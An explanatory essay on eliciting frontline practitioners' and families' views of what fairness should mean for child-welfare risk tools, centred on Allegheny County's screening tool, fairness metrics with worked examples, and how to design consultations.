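# Asking frontline practitioners what fairness means for a risk tool, with child welfare as the main case

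## The risk tools, the workers who use them, and what a fairness criterion is

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, and for most of these reports somebody has to decide whether an investigator should visit the family. Since 2016, several agencies have given the people who make that decision a risk tool, a statistical model that uses government records to score a case by the estimated chance of a later outcome. It is hard to settle whether such a tool is fair, partly because fairness has several mathematical definitions, and a tool that meets one will often fail another. One proposed way to choose among the definitions is to ask frontline practitioners, meaning the hotline screeners, investigators and supervisors who make or prepare decisions about individual cases. This is usually called elicitation, a planned procedure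 for drawing out what people value through questions, comparisons or tasks.

The child protection system comes into contact with about a third of American children before they turn 18, and Black children are 88% more likely than White children to be investigated, according to figures collected by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They add that worry about racial disparities has stalled the use of risk tools. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the best known of these tools, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), so they are not neutral observers. The child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the AFST since August 2016. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to the hotline involve a Black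 child.

### One report through the Allegheny hotline

Suppose a neighbour calls about two children, aged four and nine, who seem to be alone most evenings. The person who answers asks for the children's names, ages and address, and asks who looks after them and what prompted the call. Callers may stay anonymous, according to Allegheny County's *Reporting Child Abuse or Neglect (younger than 18 years of age)*.

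State staff put every report into one of two legal classes. A Child Protective Services report alleges abuse as the state statute defines it, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Services reports mostly allege neglect, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. The neighbour's report alleges neglect, as most reports do. In 2017 the county received 15,768 reports, of which 11,751 were General Protective Services allegations, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs the hotline. The county uses the AFST score only in these discretionary cases.

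A call screener checks the details with the caller, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from 21 sources. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In April 2019 the unit had 23 screener posts, with as few as four people on duty on a weekend evening. Screeners could read these records before the tool existed, but a single case can involve hundreds of data elements. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) described the tool's purpose as condensing this information, especially when the call gives an incomplete picture.

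The screener then runs the AFST, which scores each child on the report from 1 to 20 but displays only the highest score. If the nine-year-old scores 12 and the four-year-old 16, the screener sees 16.

What happens next depends on county policy as well as the score. Allegheny County DHS describes the rules as of April 2024 in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to screening in, which means sending the report on for investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out, which means closing the report without an investigation. The neighbour's report triggers neither protocol. The low-risk rule used to be much narrower,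 requiring a score under 11 and all children to be at least 12 (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). Changing a rule like this changes which families get a visit, even if the model stays the same.

The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. If the child is unsafe, a caseworker sets out within two hours, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Report child abuse & neglect*. Otherwise a screened-in report goes to an investigator, who never sees the score. The investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The agency may then drop the matter or open a case, which can lead to monitoring, services or, often as a last resort, a court order removing the child from home. An informal hearing follows within 72 hours of a removal. Under the first version of the AFST, about 9% of screened-in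 neglect reports led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

### What the score predicts, and how far it binds

The AFST estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The county's current page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal differs from harm because a child can suffer harm that nobody detects, and a court can remove a child whom others would have left at home. Removal is the label, the recorded outcome that stands in for harm, and its flaws also affect any fairness figure computed from it.

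Version 2 of the model, which came into use at the end of 2018, drew on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. Its builders started with 451 candidate variables and kept 126 after fitting a LASSO regression, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. They trained the model on records of children whose reports the county had investigated. The scores, from 1 to 20, are ranks rather than probabilities. Each step covers five percent of the child records, so a score of 20 puts a child in the five percent with the highest predicted risk. A third version was in use by July 2019.

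The score is advice, and the county says on its current page that the tool should "support, not replace, professional judgment". Supervisors did use their judgment with the first version, screening in 61% of the reports that the tool labelled "mandatory" screen-ins and 31% of those it scored as low risk. What happens to a family therefore depends on human discretion as well as the tool, and a fairness criterion can apply to the scores or to the decisions.

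### Counting the errors

A fairness criterion is a statement in ordinary words of what must be true for a tool or decision to be fair, for example "innocent Black families should not come under suspicion more often than innocent White families". A fairness metric is a number computed from data that measures how well a tool or decision meets a criterion. Most of these metrics are calculated from a table that compares predictions with outcomes.

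The table contains two kinds of error. A false positive is a flagged case in which the outcome never occurs, and a false negative is an unflagged case in which it does. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the consequences of each at a hotline, where a false positive burdens a family with an investigation and a false negative can end in a child's death.

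Take an invented tool that flags some reports as high risk, and two invented groups of 100 children each. In group A, courts later remove 40 children:

| Group A | Removed within two years | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives, TP) | 15 (false positives, FP) | 45 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 45 (true negatives, TN) | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

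In group B, courts later remove 20:

| Group B | Removed within two years | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, is 40% in A and 20% in B.

In the formulas, let Y = 1 if a court removes the child and 0 if not, and let F = 1 if the tool flags the report and 0 if not. S is the score, G is the group, and X is everything else the model takes in. P(F = 1 | G = a) is the share of reports in group a that the tool flags.

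### The criteria

Unawareness means that the model does not use the sensitive attribute. If two cases differ only in recorded race, they get the same score:

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every x

This criterion concerns what goes into the model, so the tables can't be used to check it. The AFST meets it for race, which the county says it left out because including it did not improve accuracy. The criterion's weakness is that other variables can carry the same information. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) gives zip code as an example, and the county names criminal justice history.

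Statistical parity requires that the tool flag each group at the same rate:

P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

The invented tool fails statistical parity, with 45% flagged in one group and 35% in the other. The first AFST also failed, if a score of 15 or more counts as a flag. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of White children scored in that range. An unaware tool can evidently miss statistical parity by a fair amount. Cheng and colleagues repeat a standard objection to the criterion, that a tool could satisfy it by flagging children accurately in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages match.

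Equalized odds takes the outcome into account. Among children whom no court removes, the groups should have equal false positive rates, and among those whom a court does remove, equal false negative rates:

FP / (FP + TN) equal across groups, and FN / (FN + TP) equal across groups

or, in one line, P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for y = 0 and y = 1. The invented tool passes. Its false positive rate is 15/60 in group A and 20/80 in group B, both 25%, and its false negative rate is 10/40 and 5/20, again 25%.

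Predictive parity turns the question round, starting from the flag and asking how often the outcome follows:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b), where each side is TP / (TP + FP)

The invented tool fails this criterion badly. A flag comes true in 30 of 45 cases in group A (67%) and in 15 of 35 in group B (43%). A flag on a group B family is therefore more likely than not to be a false alarm, although the error rates are identical in both groups. This happens because the groups have different base rates, which in general prevents an imperfect tool from meeting all of these criteria at once.

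Calibration applies the same idea to each score separately, where predictive parity pools everything above the line:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) for every score s

If 30% of the group A children who score 16 are later removed from home by court order, then 30% of the group B children who score 16 should be too. The actual removal rate at each score has to be measured. For a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that children who scored 20 had a 35% chance of removal within two years, while those who scored below 9 had a chance of less than 5%.

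Individual fairness drops groups altogether and requires that similar cases get similar treatment. A common way to write it is

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

where d measures how different two cases are and L is a constant that limits how fast the score may change with that difference. Everything hangs on d. Cheng and colleagues used a weighted distance, √Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)², in which pᵢ and qᵢ are the values of the i-th fact in two cases and wᵢ is the importance that somebody assigns to it. Is a parent who has been sober for two weeks like one who is still drinking? The formula needs an answer before it can be used, and cannot supply one.

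The size of the disparity an evaluator finds depends on the fairness criterion. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured the county's decisions before the AFST was introduced and found that screeners sent on reports involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports involving White children, which is a failure of statistical parity. The gap in the same decisions was 6 points among reports with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards. It was 8.8 to 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, a comparison closely related to equalized odds because it holds the outcome fixed. After the county introduced the tool, the 11-point gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the rates of both kinds of error, judged by later removals, fell for both Black and White children.

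### Why ask the people who do the work

Choosing which criterion should govern is a value judgment that arithmetic can't settle. Equal false positive rates matter most to parents who have done nothing to warrant a visit, and equal false negative rates matter most to children in danger. Calibration matters to a supervisor who wants a score of 16 to mean the same thing for every family. The people who build models have no special training in weighing these values. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) cites interview studies in which AI developers were often ill-equipped to make such choices alone. In child welfare, the disagreement is older than the software. Scherz (2011), in *Protecting Children, Preserving Families*, traced it to the unresolved tension between protecting children and keeping families together, and argued that earlier risk assessment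 tools, which lacked a clear directive, allowed the conflict to be "papered over" by an appearance of technical order. Asking practitioners what fairness means at least makes the conflict explicit.

Workers also know things that are missing from the data. Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of Douglas County team meetings covering 207 reports. Caseworkers considered how far to trust the person reporting (a doctor more than a parent in the middle of a divorce), which relatives the child actually stayed with, and what help the family was already getting. In one case they thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not spend the night. This knowledge matters for individual fairness because it determines which cases are alike. Some evidence suggests that it is useful and not merely a rationalization. In *Better Together?*,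 Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment in Colorado that randomly gave child-protection teams access to a risk score. One team noted scores of 8, 2 and 1, then discussed the family's use of a crisis center and its need for case management. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, and Rittenhouse and colleagues interpreted the pattern of results as a sign that the score freed workers to concentrate on other features of the allegation.

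Designers can miss such facts even when they aim for equity. Cheng and colleagues describe a plan for school start times in Boston that was intended to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. The plan did not account for families with children at different schools, and this would have been hardest on poorer parents with inflexible jobs. It failed for lack of support.

The remaining argument is a practical one, that workers may ignore a tool they think is unfair. There is good evidence that workers ignore tools, at least in some places. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. But the caseworkers set scores aside because they found them uninformative or wrong, and the researchers saw no principled resistance to the tool. In Northampton County, however, scores did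 affect decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized test covering 4,752 children's referrals there. Giving supervisors a score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later maltreatment reports.

Allegheny falls in between. In a survey six months after the launch, half of the screeners were confident that the AFST could assess risk. Those who doubted it often said that it did not account for families who were improving. According to the county, supervisors overrode so many high scores partly because these often belonged to older children whose current allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect to staff. Hospital data showed that these children did face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-injury. *AI Mismatches* (2025) explains that the tool predicts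 foster care as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while workers look at whether the child is safe now. This is a disagreement about what the tool should measure rather than a lack of trust. The county has sometimes given way. It added the current allegation to version 2 because screeners asked for it, although the designers had wanted screeners to judge the allegation themselves.

### The case for leaving the choice to law

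There is a serious case that workers should not decide any of this. A fairness criterion affects which families face intrusion or danger, and in a democracy such decisions normally belong to legislators, courts and officials whom voters can remove. Screeners are unelected and work for the agency the criterion would regulate. They also have a stake in the answer, since a missed death is likely to bring more blame than a needless visit. Eiermann and colleagues mention slight evidence of such caution. Douglas County workers who could see the risk scores screened in somewhat more high-risk cases, possibly because they feared false negatives. Screeners may also learn less from experience than one would hope. Before the AFST, those in Allegheny did not learn what happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to find out which of their judgments were wrong.

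Legislators already make some of these choices. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report in the abuse class, whatever its score. It also lets an unfounded allegation stay in the county's case system for only one year and 120 days, after which the model can no longer use it.

For neglect reports, though, the law leaves the decision to the county and does not specify how many needless investigations are acceptable to avoid missing one child in danger. Setting a threshold settles that question, and if officials do not settle it deliberately, administrators and developers do so by default. Consulting workers does not require giving them this authority. Having them advise the officials who hold it seems more defensible.

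A harder objection is that workers are the wrong people to consult, or that too few of them are the right ones. The county held community meetings about the AFST and invited more than 30 groups to the open ones. But *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that the evaluation of how the county introduced the tool counted agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders, and families as data subjects. According to the paper, nobody in that process raised as an ethical question whether signs of poverty should count as signs of risk. The county dropped public-benefit records from version 2, but the reason it gave was that the current data no longer matched the data used to build the original model.

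## Deciding which question to put and whom to ask

A parent and a hotline screener can both call a risk tool unfair and mean different things. The parent may mean that an investigator came to the house and went through the kitchen cabinets, while the screener may mean that a risk score of 16 seems too high for the family in the report. Unless the interviewer decides beforehand what people should judge, nobody can compare the answers or turn them into a metric.

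### The score, the decision or the whole system

A model produces the score, and a worker makes the decision. The system includes both of them and everyone else involved, from the people who phone the hotline to the judge who orders a removal. Judging one of these three fair or unfair doesn't settle whether the others are. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* cites an analysis that compared how often Allegheny's hotline screened in Black and White children. The disparity was 9% with workers making the decisions and would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. Anyone who defines fairness as statistical parity would judge the scores much more harshly than the decisions.

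Screeners see the score, but investigators don't, and the county doesn't disclose it to families or their attorneys either, according to the Associated Press. A parent who is asked about the score is therefore guessing, or answering about the visit instead. It seems better to ask separately whether two reports should get the same score, whether both families should get a visit, and whether the county should use jail records for this at all.

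Participants often care most about the child welfare system itself. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops where the director of a private child-welfare agency argued that six open cases on a family's record show six occasions when the agency failed to help. Others wanted to use the same data to evaluate reporters, foster homes and caseworkers. An agency could write fairness criteria from these remarks, but it could not meet those criteria by adjusting the AFST's scores.

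The interviewer also has to decide which groups to compare. Race is the usual choice. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (National Children's Advocacy Center, 2026) summarizes a 2025 review by Bull, Kisely and colleagues, which found that only 4 of 11 machine-learning models for child protection incorporated group fairness, and that those compared groups by race or ethnicity. Participants in the workshops also worried about bias against poor families, people with mental illness and people who had grown up in foster care. They may never raise these concerns if the interviewer asks only about race.

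### Whether "do not build this" is an allowed answer

Agencies often consult people about a tool they already have or have decided to buy, which limits what the answers can change. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Two of its five authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had helped build the AFST. Auckland University of Technology's project page, *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, describes the format as structured participatory design. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the team partnered with a child welfare agency and asked participants about scenarios tied to specific design choices.

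Brown and colleagues' main finding was that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's low comfort with algorithms. They proposed greater transparency and better communication as remedies. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) explains the discomfort more fully. Participants objected to decisions that centred on a family's deficits because they thought such decisions perpetuated bias and deepened distrust.

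One scenario about a young mother suggests that better communication is a weak remedy. In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides, Chouldechova (2020) reported that participants approved of offering the mother support such as home visits. They found it threatening to say that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and more threatening to say 4 in 5. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency that uses a tool can follow that wish only by not mentioning it, which is the opposite of transparency. Participants may have preferred that the agency not use a tool for this purpose, but questions about how to word a message can't establish that.

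Stapleton and colleagues, including Chouldechova, asked the question directly. Working independently of any agency, they held seven Zoom workshops with 35 people in all, four to seven at a time. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how risk models work, followed by an hour of discussion on three questions: what an ideal system for protecting children would aim for, what the pros and cons of risk models are, and what workers and interventions would look like in that system. In the last 20 minutes, participants each wrote down at least four ideas for changing the tools or the system, then commented on one another's.

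Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that the tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust the system to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Participants suggested giving money directly to families, reducing caseloads, and building a tool to advise mandated reporters (people such as teachers, who must by law report suspected abuse) when a call is unnecessary. A few saw some use for risk models while larger reforms were under way.

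According to an appendix, 19 participants moved from neutral to disagreement on the survey question about outcomes between the start and end of the workshop. Unless one of the figures is wrong, everyone who opposed the tools at the end had arrived neutral. Stapleton and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the workshops had not significantly changed people's views. Several features of the design could have pushed participants toward opposition. The invitation said that the groups would identify people's "concerns", and the facilitators left earlier groups' comments in the shared documents for later groups to read. Learning how a tool works can be a good reason to turn against it, but the number of participants who did so is a poor guide to how common opposition is among parents or caseworkers generally.

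Stapleton and colleagues concede that their independence also had a drawback, since agencies have no reason to listen to them. Researchers who work with an agency may have influence, but over a narrower set of choices. A county that runs its own elicitation could allow refusal as an answer and announce beforehand what it will do if many people give it. For example, it could promise that the director will reply in writing before any contract is signed. It should ask the question before and after explaining the tool, since opinions may change. If the county has already decided to keep the tool whatever people say, it should tell participants at the start. Those who object can still organize elsewhere, as parents and teachers did in St. Paul, Minnesota, where they blocked an algorithm for identifying children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

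### What law and policy have already settled

Existing rules make some answers impossible to adopt, whatever participants want. A Pennsylvania county must investigate every report classed as abuse, so there is little point in asking its screeners whether a low risk score should close one. Reading the rules before choosing the questions saves everyone's time. In *Operationalizing Justice*, Rodriguez, Hall and colleagues (2025) read New York State's child welfare policies to find out what working definitions of justice they contain.

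The researchers collected policies current in 2020 and generated initial themes with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Readers then coded 379 New York policies. The researchers narrowed the material to 5,746 excerpts about the rules of the child protective process. The lead author spent six months drawing principles from these excerpts, and a second researcher then helped refine them for three more months. The team used a language model that measures similarity between sentences to retrieve the 20 excerpts closest to each principle, then read them to find examples and adjust the definitions.

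The paper counts thirteen principles, although its tables list twelve:

| Principle | What a rule of this kind does |
|---|---|
| Transparency | States what an agency must make public, or may not |
| Well-being | Concerns health, or physical or emotional well-being, usually the child's |
| Dignified experience | Treats life as paramount |
| Autonomy of children | Leaves a choice to the person concerned, such as a child's consent to a trial discharge |
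| Proprietary rights of family relations | Treats family members as belonging to one another |
| Liberty of faith | Gives religion weight in a decision |
| Relationships of care | Defines how the people in a case are related by blood, birth or association |
| Protecting from exposure to harm | Aims to avoid harm, sometimes at any cost |
| Standards for action | Sets a way to adjudicate between all sides |
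| Fairness | Requires a decision that suits the situation and its context |
| Accountability | Says who is responsible and what happens if they fail |
| Equity | Recognizes that a decision depends on context, as when tribal custom helps to establish who is a child's custodian |

Fairness in this sense is closer to individual fairness than to any comparison between groups. None of the twelve definitions mentions error rates or requires equal treatment rates by race, so the New York policies seem to leave open the choice between, say, equalized odds and calibration. Case law, guidance documents and federal policy might narrow that choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not examine them. They also warn against assuming that other states define justice the same way.

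Policy may conflict with what participants ask for. Parents and workers in the Stapleton workshops wanted tools to consider families' strengths, and *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes the focus on deficits as a consistent finding of research in this area. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that giving more weight to family strengths would directly conflict with the principle of protecting children from harm, and that tools which introduce new values are likely to fail unless policy changes too. That may overstate the conflict, since a family strength, such as a grandmother next door who takes the children every evening, can also be evidence about how much danger the children face. Still, an interviewer should find out whether a participant wants the tool to follow the present rule or wants the rule changed.

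Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that some tools failed because they served one or two principles and neglected the rest. Their example is Birth Match, which flags a newborn if a parent has previously lost parental rights or has another child in foster care. They think it favours protection and accountability over family rights, relationships of care and transparency. They offer this as a conjecture, which a study of documents can't test.

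The example also shows why terms need translating before an interview. The paper says the system is prone to "type II errors", which normally means missed cases. But the errors it describes are needless interventions, because the tool intervenes with many families to prevent a harm that occurs in less than 1% of high-risk cases. An interviewer should instead ask a screener about "a visit to a family where nothing was wrong".

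### Whether workers may speak for families

Interviewing only staff would be cheaper and quicker, but it would leave out children and parents. Two ethnographies of child welfare agencies, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), studied only caseworkers, and both name this omission as a limitation. *Which Humans?* (2025) warns that designing these tools without caseworkers, foster youth and foster families can harm young people and lead caseworkers to leave. Cheng and colleagues interviewed both parents and social workers in their 2021 study.

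A staff-only study would lose little if parents and workers held the same views, and Stapleton and colleagues found that they often agreed. Both groups said that the system punished families when it should support them, and both objected to the use of zip codes and demographic data. Workers criticized their own agencies more than the researchers had expected, though the researchers acknowledge that critics may have been more likely to volunteer. Some of the agreement between workers and parents came from people who belonged to both groups. Ten participants, including an agency administrator and a field director, said they had been investigated themselves and also had experience or education in child social work.

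Workers and parents differed more in their fears. Workers expected to be blamed if they disagreed with a high score and a child later died. Parents expected more surveillance, and one mother said she would have to fight "this computer system" as well as the agency. A worker thought good social workers already knew which of their cases were high risk. A parent wanted agencies to stop hiring people straight out of college who had no children or life experience. Four child welfare workers in one group agreed that abolishing the child welfare system would be best, while several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it.

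Workers who judge a tool's fairness have some personal stake in the answer, because they want to avoid blame and because their own opinions may be in the data. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* mentions tools that predict risk from a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* studied WARM, a structured risk assessment that includes parents' cooperation with the agency, and found that caseworkers' biases become embedded in such assessments. A worker who calls the resulting score fair is partly endorsing ratings that they or their colleagues entered earlier. Workers can also manipulate a tool to get the result they want. One told Stapleton and colleagues about overriding a checklist "all the time" to escalate cases, contrary to training.

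The usual argument for asking workers is that they see cases no one else sees, and it is a strong one. A screener hears hundreds of reports, including those that end without a visit, whereas a parent has firsthand knowledge of one case. Outsiders have little chance to learn about these cases because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed. The fall in the Allegheny disparity from 20% to 9% suggests that workers were using information or judgment that the model lacked. It doesn't prove that they chose the right children, since the gap between groups can shrink even if decisions about individuals get worse.

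Knowing cases is also different from forecasting well. The National Children's Advocacy Center summarizes a 2025 experiment by Wilkins and Benett in which 581 social workers and ChatGPT answered predictive questions about 12 anonymized referrals. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of them, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The reply justifies consulting workers about which cases are alike, which records mislead and what a database entry means in practice. It gives them no special standing to say how many needless visits are acceptable for each child protected, because families receive the visits and should answer that for themselves. But parents can't fully speak for children, since a parent under investigation may want fewer visits even when the child needs one. Adults who were in foster care can help speak for children, but Stapleton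 and colleagues recruited few of them.

### Pay, employers and confidentiality

Stapleton and colleagues paid participants $50 for a 90-minute session and two surveys of five to ten minutes each, or about $27 to $30 an hour. Staff should take part during working hours, with someone covering their shifts. Otherwise the interviewer would mostly meet day-shift workers, because a hotline has few people to spare on evenings and weekends.

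Workers may also fear for their jobs. Stapleton and colleagues anonymized responses partly because agencies might retaliate against staff who spoke freely. Anonymity is harder to maintain inside one county. If a report quotes "a Black screener on the night shift," everyone in a unit of 23 screeners may know who said it. Outside researchers should therefore hold the list of participants themselves and remove such details before the agency sees anything.

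Supervisors should not choose the participants or sit in on their sessions. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* cites a study in which workers sought a supervisor's approval to override a score they thought was wrong, and few people will complain freely about overrides to the person who approves them.

The danger for parents is that something they say will reach a caseworker. Stapleton and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever been under investigation but did not ask about removals or other painful experiences. They held two workshops for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organization helped run them. One participant, a psychologist and attorney, still speculated that the inventors of the tools were behind the study and wanted to prepare for objections. A county can't claim to be independent, so it should say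 who is paying and who will read the transcripts. Any facilitator with a legal duty to report suspected abuse should disclose it before the discussion starts.

Both groups also need a plain explanation of the tool. Only two of the 35 workshop participants had significant technical knowledge of risk models. Workers may not know more. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* found that caseworkers didn't adequately understand the algorithms they used and recognized the automated parts of their work only when explicitly asked about them.

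### A sample plan for one county

Suppose a county with a hotline the size of Allegheny's wants to know what fairness should mean for its screening tool. It could start with 56 people:

| Role | Number | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 12 | They hear the caller and see the score. This is about half the unit, which leaves enough people to answer calls |
| Investigators | 12 | They visit the homes and can describe what the report left out, without having seen the score |
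| Screening supervisors | 4 | They make the final decision and know why colleagues override scores |
| Parents whose investigation closed without a case | 12 | They are the likeliest to have borne the cost of a false positive |
| Parents whose children a court removed | 8 | They have lived through the outcome that the tool predicts |
| Adults who were in foster care as children | 8 | They can speak about both missed danger and removal |

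Half of these people work for the agency and half do not, so that neither group is overlooked. Foster parents and mandated reporters are left out because the question is about screening. If the tool were for choosing placements, foster parents would need to be asked.

The numbers depend on how rare a view the county wants to hear. If a share p of a large group holds some view, the chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one of them is

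1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in five holds a view, the chance of including at least one of them is 93% with 12 people, 83% with 8 and 59% with 4. Because the chance is so low with 4, a county with only four or five screening supervisors should invite them all. Screeners are also a small group, which raises the chance. If 5 of the 23 hold a view, a random sample of 12 will include at least one of them about 99% of the time.

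These samples are much too small to estimate percentages. If 6 of the 12 parents with closed investigations preferred equal false positive rates, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all such parents with that preference would run from about 21% to 79%. The county should use the sessions to find out which criteria people hold and why, and not report the result as a vote.

The county can choose screeners and investigators at random from the staff roster, reserving some places for people who work evening and weekend shifts. Parents are harder to reach. An organization that supports them will have their trust, but its members may be practised critics. The one that helped Stapleton and colleagues find 13 participants, for example, also trained parent advocates. A letter to randomly selected families whose cases have closed would reach a wider range of people, though some will be frightened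 to hear from the agency again. The county could recruit half the parents each way, have all replies go to the outside researchers, and check whether the two groups answer differently. Since more than half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child, at least half the parents should be Black.

Groups of four to six people with the same role would require 11 sessions. Paying the 28 family members and former foster youth $50 each would cost the county $1,400. Stapleton and colleagues note that the developers of Allegheny's tool received over $1 million. The family sessions should come first, so that the interviewer can take parents' criteria to the screeners and ask what would happen at the hotline if the county adopted them.

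## Interviewing workers in their own words and in front of the model

A researcher can ask screeners what fairness means without showing them a tool, or show them a model's predictions and ask which ones look unfair. Researchers have tried both in child welfare, and the answers covered rather different topics. In open conversations, workers brought up caseloads, foster placements, money and supervisors. People who were shown predictions talked about error rates and which facts a model should use.

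### Four questions for ten workers

Ahn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative exploration of child welfare workers' decision-making experiences and perspectives on fairness*, held focus groups with workers from one California agency. Ten people took part, each with at least six months' experience there. An earlier conference version, *Qualitative Exploration of Decision-Making Experiences Among Child Welfare Workers* (Ahn, Putnam-Hornstein and McCroskey, 2023), lists the four questions. Slightly reworded, they were:

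1. What kinds of decisions do you make in your work?
2. What does fairness mean to you when you make them?
3. When you think about whether your decisions are fair, how do you feel about your organization's policies and procedures?
4. What would ideally fair decision-making look like in public child welfare?

Starting with decisions seems sensible, because a screener who has just described closing a report about two children alone in the evenings will probably have that report in mind when the interviewer brings up fairness. The third question lets workers separate their own views from their employer's, since a person can apply a rule even-handedly and still think it's a bad one. None of the questions mentions algorithms, race or mistakes, so those subjects come up only if a participant raises them.

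Ahn and colleagues sorted the discussions into six themes: workers' responsibilities, the characteristics of their decisions, the factors that complicate those decisions, perspectives on fairness, threats to fairness, and suggestions for improving it. The journal article has five themes. They found that workers rely on a wide range of information that the agency's data systems don't hold, much as the caseworkers in Douglas County did. They summed up the workers' idea of fairness as "promoting equitable outcomes among children and families whose circumstances may widely vary".

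This definition doesn't match any of the usual fairness metrics. Suppose the hotline hears about two families who leave young children alone at night. One mother works a night shift and can't afford a sitter, and the other could pay for one but goes out anyway. Equal treatment would mean visiting both or neither, while equitable outcomes might mean paying for child care in the first case and sending an investigator in the second. Equalized odds and calibration both take the later outcome as given and measure how well the tool predicted it, but the California workers wanted the agency to change the outcome. An evaluator could try to apply their definition by checking whether children from poor and better-off families are equally safe a year after a report, though that would test the agency more than the score.

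The definition is also vague enough for people who disagree to accept it. "Equitable" could mean that every child ends up equally safe, that every child reaches some decent minimum, or that the agency does the most for the families who start with the least. A summary of a group discussion tends to lose these differences. An interviewer who wanted to use the definition would have to go back with examples to find out which meaning each person had in mind.

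### Why similar families get different decisions

A larger set of interviews from New Zealand is the best source for a detailed account of what workers think makes decisions unfair. In *I'm in two minds about it*, Keddell and Hyslop asked why families in similar situations get different responses from the child protection agency, which amounts to asking what hinders individual fairness. In December 2016 they interviewed 26 staff, mostly social workers and supervisors, at three offices of the national agency (now Oranga Tamariki) and held six focus groups with 25 members in total.

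The interviewer asked each person to sketch how a case moves through the office, then to describe a common case with a simple decision and an unusual case with a difficult one. Later questions covered unwritten rules, how the office's thresholds compared with those elsewhere, and what contributed most to differences between workers, teams and offices. The focus groups started from a written case, and the researchers asked what would tip the decision and whether another team might see the family differently.

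Workers found the mildest and most severe cases simple. The office would close a case if the police reported a verbal argument and the family had no history, and would step in if a child arrived at hospital with a black eye and a broken arm. The difficult cases in between involved emotional abuse, children exposed to domestic violence, parents with intellectual disabilities, or a long record of low-level concerns. Earlier in the project, workers' views of risk had also varied most when the concerns were vague. An interviewer who wants to learn where practitioners' ideas of fairness differ should therefore ask about these middle cases, because clear-cut ones won't reveal much.

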